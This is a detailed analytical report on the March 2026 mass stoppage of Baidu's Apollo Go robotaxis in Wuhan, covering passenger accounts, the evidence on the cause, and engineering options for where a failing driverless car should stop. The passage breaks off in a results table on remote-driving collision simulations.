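# How Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Stopped and Stranded Passengers in Wuhan

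## What happened in Wuhan on 31 March 2026

On the evening of Tuesday, 31 March 2026, about a hundred driverless taxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan, a city of 14 million people in central China, and could not continue. The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet and AI company Baidu. Some stopped in the middle lanes of elevated ring roads, with passengers inside and traffic passing on both sides. Wuhan's traffic police attributed the stoppage to a suspected system failure and reported no injuries. Apollo Go suspended service across the city, and the press did not report passengers riding there again until August, in a few outer districts. According to an Associated Press story carried by Newsday, this was the first reported mass shutdown of robotaxis in China.

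The cars stopped on the evening of 31 March. Wang gives this date in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, published by the Chinese business outlet Jiemian News, and the entry on the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page for Baidu has the same date. The outage is often dated to April because police published their notice early on Wednesday, 1 April, and the first news stories followed that day.

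### Apollo Go and its Wuhan fleet

Baidu launched Apollo Go in August 2021. Wuhan became its largest fully driverless operating area in China, covering about 3,000 square kilometres, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a reprint of a Consumer Daily article. Commercial rides with nobody at the wheel began there in August 2022. At first the cars stayed mostly in the districts north of the Yangtze. In February 2024 they started crossing the river by bridge, which doubled both the service area and the population within reach, a Baidu manager told the Hubei Daily (黄, 刘 and 张, 2024, *武汉加速跃向全球“自动驾驶”第一城*).

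By 2026 the service was cheap, ordinary transport for many residents. *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (王, 2026), a self-published article hosted by the 21st Century Business Herald, reports that a ten-kilometre ride cost 4 to 16 yuan, compared with 18 to 30 yuan in a conventional taxi. Baidu's head, Robin Li, had announced in August 2025 that the Wuhan operation broke even per vehicle. *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, interprets this to mean that each car's income covered its direct running costs, which is well short of a profit for Apollo Go as a whole.

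It is less clear how many cars Baidu ran in the city, since the company does not publish the size of its fleet. Fortune (2024) reported more than 500 in the summer of 2024, with plans for another 1,000 by the end of that year. In April 2026 the Associated Press wrote of "hundreds" in Wuhan and more than 1,000 across all of Apollo Go's markets. An AI-generated digest beside Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) gives more than 1,000 in Wuhan alone as of late 2024, but this is hard to reconcile with the Associated Press figure and is less trustworthy. A hundred stopped cars might therefore be a tenth of the Wuhan fleet or a much larger part of it. The number on the road that Tuesday evening is also unknown, so it is unclear whether the fault stopped every car in service or only some of them, which matters for identifying the cause.

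### The evening and the night

Police in Wuhan began receiving calls at 20:57. The city's transport authority said that calls for help to the traffic police line "surged from 8:57 pm", according to a South China Morning Post quotation repeated in eWeek's *Baidu Robotaxi Failure Strands Riders in Wuhan*. Several outlets misreported this as the time of the breakdown itself. TechNode, a site that covers Chinese technology, wrote that the cars halted from 20:57 onward.

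The first cars had probably stopped a little earlier. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* reports that at around 22:40 a passenger surnamed Lu told a reporter he had been stuck on the Third Ring Road for nearly two hours. That means his car stopped somewhere between 20:40 and 21:00, though this is a rough estimate because he may have rounded the number. A log of when each car stopped would settle the matter, but Baidu has not released one.

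Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) reports that the cars stopped where they were, some of them in the fast lane, instead of pulling into an emergency lane. Witnesses cited by TechNode saw cars stopped with their hazard lights flashing in fast lanes or in the center of elevated roads. Wuhan's ring roads are mostly elevated urban expressways with several lanes of fast traffic and no traffic lights, so a stopped car there is much more dangerous than one at a downtown junction.

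Traffic police, transport officials and Apollo Go staff went out to the cars together. According to TechNode, they went from car to car, getting passengers out and towing the cars away, and had reached everyone still stranded by the early hours of 1 April. Traffic then gradually recovered. Local media reported that some passengers had spent nearly two hours in their cars.

The Wuhan traffic police posted a notice on the social network Weibo just after that night's work ended. They said they had received multiple reports of Apollo Go cars stopped in the middle of roads and unable to move. Officers and company staff had responded, and the passengers had got out safely, with no injuries reported in the notice. The police's preliminary judgment was that a system failure was to blame, and they were still investigating.

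### How many cars stopped

Police did not say in their Weibo statement how many vehicles had stopped. Bloomberg's story, which Insurance Journal ran as *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers*, drew on that statement and said the number was unclear. The widely reported figure of at least 100 came from a traffic police officer who spoke in a video by The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports the officer's remarks separately from the official statement. The Associated Press attributed "more than 100" to the statement itself. Given how Reuters and Bloomberg handled the same statement, AP seems to have merged two sources.

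Other figures are less well sourced. In July, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the technology pages of the Chinese portal Phoenix, estimated 80 to 100 cars on the Second and Third Ring Roads and other main roads, without naming a source. TechNode reported "nearly dozens", citing witnesses and passengers, none of whom could have seen more than a stretch of road. The officer's count is the best available, but it is still one person's spoken estimate, made before any investigation had finished and offered as a minimum.

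The same officer said the doors could be opened, but some passengers hesitated to get out because of the heavy traffic and called the police instead. This is consistent with the police statement, included in GDN Online's fuller copy of the Reuters story, that passengers were able to leave the vehicles safely. There is no good evidence that any door failed to open, so "trapped", the word used in many reports, refers to passengers who stayed inside because of the traffic.

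### Collisions

Several of the stopped cars seem to have been hit, or to have caused crashes between other vehicles. Wang mentions online videos of robotaxis with rear-end damage. WIRED's *Robotaxi Outage in China Leaves Passengers Stranded on Highways* finds signs of at least three collisions in posts on Chinese social media. One man wrote that he was driving at over 40 miles an hour (about 65 kilometres an hour) when the car ahead swerved around a stationary robotaxi, and that he could not react in time and hit the robotaxi. His photographs show an orange SUV on its way to the tow yard with its front right fender torn off. A woman in Wuhan told WIRED that she had driven past a white minivan after another rear-end crash.

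The SUV driver's account describes a familiar hazard on fast roads. When the car in front changes lanes to avoid an obstacle, the driver behind, whose view that car had blocked, can see the obstacle only at short range, even if they are paying attention.

These accounts are consistent with the police finding of no injuries. A crash can tear off a fender and leave both drivers unhurt, and the police wrote about injuries, not damage. But officers reached their finding within hours, while crews were still clearing roads or had only just stopped, and a stiff neck may take a day to appear. No later police count of crashes or injuries has come to light. TechNode's "multiple rear-end collisions" and WIRED's "at least" three are compatible, and both rest on what bystanders and drivers chose to post, so the true number could well be higher.

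### Suspension and partial return

Accounts of the next day conflict. Apollo Go's customer service told Wang that operations in Wuhan had resumed and declined to give details. But the Consumer Daily article and 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a news item from August, both report that customer service confirmed on 1 April that the company had stopped taking orders citywide. TechNode reported that service had been suspended citywide and was gradually resuming.

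Residents' observations over the following months also suggest that service was suspended. In late June, 王 reported rows of Apollo Go cars standing under sun covers in a remote car park. The app still listed Wuhan among its open cities and let users choose a pick-up point, then told them that no car was free. 王 also wrote that residents had last seen the cars on the road nearly two months earlier, which would allow for some service in April. But this is weak evidence, because the same article says nearly two months had passed since the outage, when it had been almost three. The halt also extended beyond Wuhan. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reported a national pause on new permits for driverless cars, which had ended by late July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (2026).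 By the end of June, Apollo Go was running normally in Suzhou, Chongqing, Chengdu and Shenzhen, while Nanjing, Hefei and some other cities still had no service.

At the start of August, users in Wuhan began to post that they could call a car again in the Economic and Technological Development Zone and in the Caidian and Hanyang districts, which lie away from the busiest parts of the center. The Consumer Daily article, which FintecDaily republished on 5 September, reported that the return was uneven. People in the development zone completed rides, while people in Caidian could place an order but then wait a long time with no car accepting it. Industry insiders in the article described a small, tentative restart on simpler suburban roads.

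In November, however, around the time of Baidu's third-quarter results, local authorities told a resident that Apollo Go was conducting road tests in the development zone to prepare for bringing back its commercial pilot in batches. 虎嗅网 reported the answer on 27 November, and stated in the same paragraph that some areas had gradually resumed operation after months of corrective work. The authorities' answer suggests that commercial service had not been running continuously since August. The August rides may have been part of testing, or service may have begun and then shrunk again. Either way, full commercial service had not returned to Wuhan by late November, eight months after the outage.

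### Terms for a car that cannot go on

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that do all the driving while switched on. Engineers grade driving automation from 0 to 5, and Apollo Go's cars operate at Level 4. At that level, the system drives within set conditions, such as a particular area, certain kinds of road and tolerable weather, and must handle its own failures without a human taking over. Wang's article gives a shorter definition, systems "designed to operate without human intervention in most conditions", but it omits the requirement to handle failures, the part that mattered on 31 March. A robotaxi has no person in the driver's seat to take over, as cars at lower levels of automation do.

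When a Level 4 car cannot continue its trip, it performs a minimal risk maneuver to bring itself to a stop. The stopped state it aims for is called the minimal risk condition. Chinese press reports use "minimal risk strategy" for much the same thing. "Minimal" means the least risk available to that car at that moment, which may still be too much. A car on the shoulder and a car in the fast lane of an elevated road may both have completed a minimal risk maneuver, even though the levels of danger are very different. The crudest version is to stop in a lane that other traffic is using, because the car only has to brake.

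The cars also depend on Apollo Go's backend, the servers and control center that connect to them over mobile networks. Staff there can give remote assistance, which means advising the car or approving an action, such as passing a badly parked truck, while the car still drives itself. In remote driving, a person at a distance steers and brakes, so it ends at once if the connection drops. A car that loses only remote assistance can, in principle, still sense the road, steer, and find somewhere to stop.

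China's regulators are writing that principle into a mandatory national standard. The industry ministry released a draft for comment in February 2026, according to a Consumer Daily article that FintecDaily reprinted. The drafters finished a later version on 16 June and submitted it for approval. According to 王's summary, that version allows operators to use remote assistance, but the automated driving system should not depend on it to drive. If communication becomes unstable or the assistance fails, the car must respond reasonably with its own systems, for example by making a safe stop. At the time of the outage in March, the standard was still a draft and not yet binding, though Apollo Go's engineers could have known it was coming.

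### The evidence on the cause

The only official finding is the police's preliminary judgment of a suspected "system failure." That could mean a fault in the cars' software, a crashed server, or a broken connection between the cars and the server. Reuters described the outage in its headline as "caused by" system failure, but reported in the story that the cause was still under investigation.

Apollo Go's messages to passengers were more specific but inconsistent. A screen in one car reported a malfunction of the driving system. The agent who answered the emergency call from that car told the passenger it was a network fault, according to a Red Star News account quoted in the Consumer Daily article. In the car of Wang's interviewee, an automated voice blamed a "network issue" about half an hour after the stop. These statements carry some weight because they came from the company, but they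 are only weak evidence of the cause. A call agent on a chaotic evening reads from a script or repeats what a supervisor has said, and "network" could mean the public mobile network, Baidu's internal network, or simply something that is not working.

Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, told Jiemian News that a breakdown in communication between the vehicles and the backend was more likely than a failure in the driving software to have stopped so many cars at once. A hundred cars do not develop separate faults in one evening, so something they shared must have failed, and the backend and the link to it are obvious candidates. But a defective software update, or a mistaken command sent to the whole fleet, would also stop many cars together while the connection stayed up. To choose between these explanations, one would need to know whether every car on the road stopped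 or only some, and whether they stopped within seconds of each other or over many minutes. Zhu cited no records of this kind.

An industry insider told The Paper that the cars had probably met an unexpected situation that triggered a safety self-check, and that the system had stopped them deliberately to stay safe. He compared it to San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights and robotaxis from the American company Waymo stopped in the streets. He did not say what the unexpected situation in Wuhan was, but his account is compatible with Zhu's inference, because a lost connection could have triggered the self-check. Analysts in TechNode's report suggested that either abnormal cloud communication or a weakness in the algorithms had activated a "safe stop" function.

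Over the summer, news coverage began to present conjecture about the cause as fact. A 9 July commentary in 凤凰网科技 said the root cause of the accident was an interruption of communication between the cars and the backend cloud platform, which triggered the minimal risk strategy and stopped the cars on the spot. The portal's August article blamed a "cloud system failure" instead. These are different claims, since either the servers or the connection can fail while the other works. Neither article names a source. The Consumer Daily article called the event a large-scale cloud failure while noting, in the same sentence, that Apollo Go had not disclosed the cause. These later accounts add no evidence to what was available in the first week of April, so their repetition of the claims is no reason for greater confidence.

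On 2 April a staff member at Wuhan's transport bureau told the press that the authorities had opened a full investigation into the root cause and would publish the findings and corrective measures. As of early September, according to Consumer Daily, Apollo Go had not published the specific trigger or the details of its repairs, and had not answered questions that another news outlet sent on 26 August. The company did update the risk notice in its booking app on 18 August, listing network faults, interrupted communication, hacking and power failures among the known risks that a passenger accepts by ordering a ride. The list is broad enough to cover nearly any outage, so it cannot be read as an admission about this one. 虎嗅网's late November article gives no cause either, and no published findings from the city have turned up.

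The most likely explanation is still a lost or degraded link between the cars and the backend, because the cars stopped simultaneously and the company spoke of a network fault. This is an inference that Baidu could confirm or refute from its own logs. Even if confirmed, it would explain only part of what happened, because losing contact with a server does not by itself force a car to stop in a traffic lane. Analysts who spoke to Wang also said that communication failures should not paralyze a fleet. Tech Brew observed two days after the event that why the cars stayed in their lanes is a separate question, and neither Baidu nor the police have answered it.

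## What passengers saw, were told and did

Press reports describe seven passengers from that evening, but these may be as few as three people. A man surnamed Lu, a woman surnamed Zhou and an unnamed passenger quoted by the Chinese outlet Red Star News gave accounts that run from when their cars stopped to when they got out. The other four accounts are shorter, and some of them may also be about Lu or Zhou.

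### Lu, on the Third Ring Road

Lu's car stopped abruptly in the middle of an elevated stretch of the Third Ring Road. He told City News Service that he was terrified as large trucks sped past on both sides. Wang interviewed a Lu Guanggu, who is almost certainly the same man, since the surname, road and length of delay all match. His trip normally takes about 20 minutes.

The app still showed the trip as active. After about half an hour, an automated voice in the car said the cause was a "network issue". Lu gave City News Service a video in which he repeatedly calls the number on the rear-seat screen and the line hangs up automatically each time. He eventually got through on the company's 400 number, a national business line in China, and an agent told him a specialist would come. Nobody had come after nearly an hour, so he called the police.

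The two outlets give different accounts of how Lu got off the road. City News Service reports that traffic officers arrived at around 23:00 with an Apollo Go driver and escorted Lu off the elevated road. Wang does not mention police in the rescue, and reports that the car left the main carriageway only after the in-car SOS system responded.

A Bloomberg interview in Insurance Journal (2026) with a 26-year-old livestreamer, identified only as Luka, may explain the difference. He had posted videos of the incident before the interview. His car stopped on an expressway about 15 minutes into the trip. He reached customer service after more than a dozen calls over 30 minutes, and the agent asked him to stay in the car. After an hour inside, he called the police, who found a driver to move the car out of traffic, where he got out. He said he waited nearly two hours in total.

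Luka could well be Lu. The names are close, both men spent a long time trying to reach customer service before turning to the police, and a stop 15 minutes into the ride fits a 20-minute trip. Neither outlet confirms it. If they are the same man, the Apollo Go driver who came with the police probably took the wheel and drove him off the ring road, which one reporter described as an escort and another as the car pulling off. It would still be unclear whether the SOS call or the call to the police brought the driver. The police version is somewhat better supported, because it includes a specific time and fits the official account that officers and company staff went out together.

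A third account, from an unnamed man quoted in 凤凰网科技's August news item, is probably also Lu's. He pressed the emergency button many times, but every call was cut off. He called the official hotline more than 20 times before anyone answered, and the company's rescue staff were then slow to arrive.

Apollo Go offered Lu a free ride, presumably that evening's, plus another free trip and two 20-yuan vouchers as compensation. At Apollo Go's low Wuhan fares, each voucher would cover at least one ordinary trip. Lu told Wang that the offer did not make up for the lost time or the distress.

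### Zhou, on an elevated road

Zhou told City News Service that she got into her robotaxi at around 20:30. Prompts in the car repeatedly warned of a problem and advised her not to open the door. The car stopped suddenly on an elevated road after more than ten minutes, and she did not dare to get out.

If she described the events in order, the car kept driving after its software registered a fault. Her account doesn't include how long it drove between the first prompt and the stop, which could have been a few seconds or most of the ride.

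She called both the car's emergency contact and the app's customer service for what she described as a long time before someone answered. The agent told her, as Lu had been told, that a specialist was on the way. After an hour and a half, nobody had come. Passing traffic police then got her out, apparently not in response to her calls. She cannot have left the car much before 22:10, and she left later than that if she counted the hour and a half from the agent's promise.

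Apollo Go charged Zhou the full fare, and customer service did not mention compensation. She spoke to the press within a day of the outage, and the company may have refunded her later.

### The passenger who walked away

The third passenger's experience was much shorter. According to the Red Star News account quoted in FintecDaily's reprint of the Consumer Daily article, the car was a little jerky when it set off but followed the right route. It then turned a corner and did not move again. The account doesn't give a time or a street, but a stop just after a corner, early in the ride, suggests an ordinary city street rather than a ring road.

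The screen showed a request to stay in the car with the seat belt fastened, and a notice that the driving system was abnormal and staff would arrive in an estimated five minutes. After ten minutes nobody had come, so the passenger pressed the SOS button on the ceiling. An agent answered after ten to twenty seconds, asked about the trip, blamed a network fault and said staff were on their way. The agent also offered to refund the fare and let the passenger get out in the meantime. The door button worked, and the passenger left on foot.

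The Associated Press translated part of this account for its story in Newsday. The English version includes the five-minute estimate, the SOS call and the door, but omits the instruction to stay in the car with the belt on and the agent's offer. Its readers therefore could not see that Apollo Go gave this passenger contradictory instructions within about ten minutes. The screen advised staying in the car, while the agent was content for the passenger to leave. The agent may have judged that the street was safe enough, but the passenger mentions only questions about the trip, not about traffic.

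### The rider on RedNote and one more caller

In a post on the Chinese social media platform RedNote, translated by Information Age (2026), the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, a rider described spending more than 90 minutes on an overpass surrounded by trucks. The rider started calling customer service at about 21:00 but could not get through at first. After repeated calls, every agent who answered said that a specialist had already set out. Some time after 22:30, the order was cancelled while the rider was still on the overpass. Someone eventually rescued the rider, but the article does not specify who or when. The rider complained that the agents had offered "useless platitudes" and no way to handle the emergency.

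*Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026), on the website Oddity Central, quotes the same post as saying that the "rescue request" was cancelled, which would be considerably worse than a cancelled taxi order. The post seems more likely to mean that the taxi order closed late in the evening, because Information Age published closer to the event and Lu's app was still tracking his trip while he waited. The Chinese text of the post would settle it. What the rider paid is unknown.

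This rider, whom Spooky calls a woman, may be Zhou. In both accounts, a woman waited about an hour and a half on an elevated road while agents promised a specialist who did not come. Information Age also reproduces a post by the journalist Zeyi Yang, who wrote that one passenger needed 30 minutes just to reach a representative. That passenger could be the woman in either account or someone else.

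### Whether cars stopped before the first police reports

Going by the times Zhou gave, her car stopped before the first calls reached the police at 20:57. If she boarded at 20:30, as she remembered, and "more than 10 minutes" meant a little over ten, the car stopped between about 20:40 and 20:50. It could have stopped after 20:57 only if she rode for almost half an hour or boarded well after 20:30.

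Lu's account of when his car stopped is less reliable. His statements to City News Service also suggest that it stopped before 21:00, but Wang reports that Lu's whole journey, including the ride, took nearly two hours. If the journey ended when the police arrived at about 23:00, he set off just after 21:00 and his car stopped later still. One of these times is wrong, and it is impossible to tell which.

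At least one car, Zhou's, had probably stopped about ten minutes before the police received the first report. Such a delay would be unsurprising, because passengers tried contacting the company first, and Luka called the police only after an hour. The estimates are too rough to show whether the cars all stopped at once or their stops were spread over a quarter of an hour.

### SOS calls

TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) reports that the SOS buttons failed and the hotlines were busy. The passengers' own accounts differ. One SOS call reached a person in under twenty seconds, but the man in 凤凰网科技's item had all of his SOS calls cut off. Lu called the SOS system useless in one interview but said in the other that it eventually responded.

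None of these passengers describes a button that didn't work. A call that rings, or that the other end hangs up, has at least left the car, so the problem seems to have been in answering the calls. The passenger who walked away may have pressed the button before the lines filled up, but this is a guess because the account doesn't give the time. Full lines would also explain why Lu got a response later in the evening, when fewer people would still have been calling.

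The agents may have known little. When City News Service contacted Apollo Go, a customer service representative claimed not to know of any widespread malfunction and could look into a problem only with a vehicle number. A passenger could not have learned from a similar agent that about a hundred cars had stopped, or that the promised specialist might have to reach many other cars first.

### Doors

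Spooky writes that some people "simply couldn't open the car doors". The article appeared nine days after the outage and gives no source, and the one passenger it quotes does not mention a door. But the passenger who walked away pressed the door button and it worked, and Lu told Wang that his doors could be opened and that he stayed in because of the traffic. The police officer in The Paper's video also said the cars' doors could be opened, as does the website Wheelfront, which names no source. *Wuhan police rescue passengers stranded in robotaxis* (Liu and Chen, 2026) also attributes passengers' inability to leave to passing traffic.

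The claim that doors jammed probably came from the word "trapped", or from prompts like the one in Zhou's car. Zhou said that she dared not get out, not that she was unable to. A few doors may have stuck, since two passengers' accounts can't rule that out for a hundred cars, but so far nobody has come forward to say that theirs did.

### How far the accounts can be trusted

Three to seven people is a small, self-selected sample. Nobody has published how many passengers were in the cars, and some cars may have been empty. Bloomberg noticed Luka because he posted videos, which a livestreamer is more likely than most people to do. Reporters are also more likely to hear from someone who waited two hours among trucks than from someone who got out at a curb after five minutes and walked home. The passenger in Red Star News's account is the only one on record who got out that easily, so waits of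 90 minutes or more were probably less common than the coverage suggests.

The longest waits may be missing too. TechNode's maximum of nearly two hours seems too low, because crews were still getting people out in the early hours of 1 April. Anyone whose car stopped at around 21:00 and who got out after midnight had waited for more than three hours. Lu waited for over two hours, if he was right about when his car stopped and when he was rescued.

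Lu and Zhou both say they struggled for a long time to reach an agent, who then promised help that did not arrive within the hour. Luka and the RedNote rider report much the same difficulty, though they may not be separate witnesses. City News Service reported that many other Wuhan residents complained on social media that night about unreachable hotlines and slow responses. So more than one or two people had trouble getting help, but the share of passengers affected is unknown.

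| Passenger | Where and when the car stopped | Message in the car | Calls | Wait | Way out | Fare or offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu | Third Ring Road, elevated; about 20:40 to 21:00, perhaps later | "Network issue", after about 30 minutes | In-car calls cut off; hotline promised a specialist; then police | About two hours | Police and an Apollo Go driver at about 23:00, or after an SOS response | Two free rides and two 20-yuan vouchers |
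| Luka, perhaps the same man | Expressway, about 15 minutes into the trip | Not reported | Over a dozen calls in 30 minutes; agent asked him to stay in; then police | Nearly two hours | Someone sent by police drove the car to safety | Not reported |
| Zhou | Elevated road; about 20:40 to 20:50 | Repeated fault prompts; advice not to open the door | Long delay, then promise of a specialist | At least 90 minutes | Passing traffic police | Full fare; no mention of compensation |
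| Unnamed passenger, Red Star News | After a corner; time unknown | Stay in, belt on; staff in five minutes | SOS answered in under 20 seconds | A little over 10 minutes | Opened the door and walked away | Refund offered |
| RedNote rider, perhaps Zhou | Overpass; by about 21:00 | Not reported | Repeated calls; each agent said a specialist had set out | Over 90 minutes | Rescue, by whom unknown | Order cancelled after 22:30; charge unknown |

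## Choosing where a failing car should stop

Most passengers who described the evening of 31 March waited on expressways or elevated roads, where passing traffic made it dangerous to get out. The danger of such a wait depends largely on where the car stops, and a Level 4 car has to choose that place itself, often within seconds.

### From the fault to the standstill

The car must first detect that something is wrong. In 2023, three Shanghai city agencies issued *上海市无驾驶（安全）员智能网联汽车测试技术方案*, a technical plan for testing cars with no safety driver. It requires the automated driving system to check itself continuously and recognize failures in sensing, decision-making, power supply, steering and braking. The plan covers only Shanghai, but officials there already expected such self-checks three years before the Wuhan outage.

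*Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly 30 reasons for a car to begin a minimal risk maneuver, including a crash, a software error, flash ice, a long break in the radio link and passengers who interfere with the driving. The industry has not agreed on such a list, so the main international standard on these maneuvers, ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), leaves out how a car should detect a failure and when it should begin to stop.

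The car then has to determine which of its systems still work. If it has lost one of several sensors, it may only have a shorter sensing range and could continue more slowly, but if it has lost its steering, it cannot change lanes. The Shanghai plan lists four possible responses to a fault: continuing with part of the system, switching to an independent backup, handing over to a remote emergency operator, or performing a minimal risk maneuver. The car should also check its maps. Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service in August 2024 because of a map fault, according to the Consumer Daily article that FintecDaily reprinted.

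Next, the car needs a list of stopping places within reach, such as a shoulder, a curb, an exit ramp or, if nothing else is available, its own lane. The list depends on where the car is when the fault appears. In *Comparing Robotaxis*, the American legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith describes several rides in Wuhan in early 2025 during which Apollo Go's cars seemed to him to prefer the left lane. In China, that is the fast lane and the furthest from the shoulder. On a road with three lanes each way, a car there has to cross two lanes of traffic before it can pull over. If Apollo Go's cars still drove this way in 2026, that would help explain why some stopped in fast lanes.

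Choosing from the list means weighing the danger of standing in each place against the danger of getting there. Kröger and Brettin cite research that rates stopped positions by how often cars end up in them, how dangerous they are, and how quickly someone can resolve the situation. A car can estimate the danger from the road type and traffic speed, but it has no good way to estimate how soon help will come, especially without a working link. On 31 March, a car that estimated a field crew would arrive in five minutes would have badly underestimated the risk of staying in its lane.

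Under ISO's standard, the maneuver should stop the car in the safest achievable way, which may not be the quickest. The car should avoid sudden hard braking and keep looking for ways to reduce the risk as it slows down. It may break a traffic rule, for example by stopping in a lane, if this is the least dangerous choice. Its collision avoidance keeps running throughout. Once the maneuver has begun, the automated driving system cannot return to normal driving on its own, so a car that begins the maneuver unnecessarily will need a person to get it going again.

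Finally, the car has to warn other drivers. Under the Shanghai plan, it must turn on its hazard lights during the maneuver, pause them while changing lanes so other drivers can see the turn signal, and leave them on after the driving system shuts off. Witnesses in Wuhan saw hazard lights flashing on stopped cars, so at least some of the cars did this. The lights would have helped drivers with a clear view, but not someone following close behind a van.

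### Four ways to stop

ISO divides minimal risk maneuvers into stops in a traffic lane and stops on a shoulder. A project page from BSI, the British standards body, describes five types in all. In the simplest, the car only brakes, and in the next, it also steers to stay in its lane. The practical options for a robotaxi on a fast road are to stop immediately in its lane, stop gently in its lane, pull over, or drive on to an exit or another safe area.

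An immediate stop is the easiest for the car to carry out. Smith never saw an Apollo Go car exceed 72 kilometres an hour on Wuhan freeways with a limit of 80. From that speed, hard braking at 6 metres per second squared (m/s²) stops a car in about 33 metres and a little over three seconds. Gentle braking at 1.7 m/s² takes about 118 metres and 12 seconds, which gives drivers behind much more time to react, but the car must be able to sense its surroundings and steer for the whole distance. Either way, the car blocks the lane once it has stopped.

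Pulling over removes most of that second danger, if the shoulder is wide enough for the car. The car must also find a gap in each lane it crosses. *Optimization-based Fault Mitigation for Safe Automated Driving* (2023) describes simulations of a line of automated vehicles in which one develops a fault and has to park on the shoulder. The faulty vehicle either starts braking in its lane as soon as it receives the instruction, or waits until it has left the lane. Waiting avoids slowing the vehicles behind, but the car then enters the shoulder faster and needs a longer clear stretch of it.

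Driving on takes longest but can get the car to the best place to stop. At a reduced speed of 40 kilometres an hour, a car can reach an exit two kilometres away in three minutes. A slow car on an expressway is also a hazard, but driving slowly for three minutes may well be safer than being stopped in the same traffic for two hours.

| Option | What the car needs | Main danger while stopping | Danger once stopped |
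|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate in-lane stop | Brakes | The car behind cannot stop in time | High on a fast road, and lasts until someone moves the car |
| Gentle in-lane stop | Brakes, steering and a view of the lane ahead | Hitting something ahead over the longer distance | As for the immediate stop |
| Pull-over | Also a view to the side and rear, and a free shoulder or curb | Changing lanes in traffic | Much lower if the whole car is out of the lane |
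| Driving on to an exit or safe area | Nearly all driving functions, a known position and power for several minutes | Driving for longer with a fault | Usually lowest, if the car does not block the exit |

Different faults rule out different options in this table. Without steering, the car cannot pull over or take an exit, and braking hard may be right because the car can drift out of its lane if it rolls for long. The car should also stop quickly if it can't see ahead. If only the side or rear sensors have failed, it can still keep to its lane and brake gently, but changing lanes would be risky. Weak brakes rule out the hard stop. A car that no longer knows its position on the map may be unable to find an exit, though its sensors could still detect a shoulder beside it. If the power supply is failing, the car has to complete whichever of the four options it chooses before the power runs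 out.

In the worst case, the driving system itself fails. A separate vehicle function, which ISO calls a failure mitigation strategy, then brings the car to a controlled stop along its path. Because this function has to work when almost everything else has failed, it may be able to do little more than brake in the lane.

### What changes when the car loses its link

Losing contact with the backend does not by itself rule out any of the four options. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) points out that an automated driving system can technically still perform the whole driving task without the connection.

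It may still be sensible to end the trip, because without a link nobody can see into the cabin, answer a passenger's call or advise the car at a confusing roadworks site. Kröger and Brettin include a long interruption of the radio connection among their reasons for a minimal risk maneuver. Losing the connection is a reason to stop carrying passengers soon, but it doesn't affect whether the car can reach a shoulder first.

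Brettin, Salem and colleagues identify an important exception, in which a remote driver is steering a car through a construction site that its driving system cannot handle and the connection drops halfway. The remote driver can no longer control the car, and the driving system is in a place it was not designed for. They propose allowing remote operation only where the car can perform an adequate minimal risk maneuver on its own. They also quote a British guide, BSI Flex 1886, which calls a straight-line stop "unlikely to be a low-risk manoeuvre in many driving scenarios".

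The exception could apply to a few of the Wuhan cars. According to Smith, Apollo Go's remote drivers steer, brake and accelerate with vehicle-like controls, and he suspected that one of them had driven his car out from between two streams of merging traffic. Any car under remote control when the link failed would have lost its driver. But this could explain all the stops only if about a hundred people were each driving a car remotely at the same moment, which is very unlikely for a service whose cars drive themselves most of the time.

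A car may also stop to wait for permission even though it is able to drive. After Waymo's robotaxis stopped in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025, the company said its cars could treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes requested confirmation from a person. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* quotes the company's statement that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and delays. If Apollo Go's cars needed regular confirmation from the backend to keep moving, losing it would have stopped cars that were otherwise working. Baidu has not disclosed whether they needed such confirmation.

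### The risk to the car behind

When a remotely driven car stops as soon as its connection fails, the driver behind has no warning, because a lost connection, unlike a red light or a child in the road, is invisible from outside. In *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested this response for cars with no automation of their own. They simulated a person following such a car on a straight city road. At the start of each run, the connection fails and the car in front brakes to a standstill.

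The starting positions came from uniD, a set of drone recordings of real traffic on a straight urban road with a 50 km/h limit. The team searched each video frame for pairs of vehicles in which one was following the other. They kept a pair only if the follower was a car or van, had been following for at least a second, pointed in nearly the same direction as the vehicle ahead, and was no more than a metre out of line with it. They discarded pairs with pedestrians, bicycles or motorcycles close by. This left about 186,000 starting scenes, each with the recorded speeds and gap.

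Two models stood in for the following driver. In the sudden braking model, the driver does nothing during the reaction time and then brakes at a constant 3.41 m/s², a value between everyday and emergency braking. The other, called the intelligent driver model, adjusts speed continuously:

acceleration = *a* × [1 − (*v*/*v*₀)⁴ − (*s*\*/*s*)²]

Here *a* is the driver's maximum acceleration, *v* the current speed, *v*₀ the desired speed, *s* the gap to the car in front and *s*\* the desired gap. When the actual gap is much smaller than the desired one, the last term dominates and the driver brakes, again at no more than 3.41 m/s². The team added a reaction delay to this model as well.

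They ran every scene with the front car braking at 3.41 m/s² and again at half that rate. The percentages below are the shares of start scenes that ended in a collision.

| Reaction time of the driver behind | Harder braking ahead, sudden braking model | Harder braking ahead, intelligent driver model | Gentler braking ahead, sudden braking model | Gentler braking ahead, intelligent driver model |
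|---|---|---|---|---|
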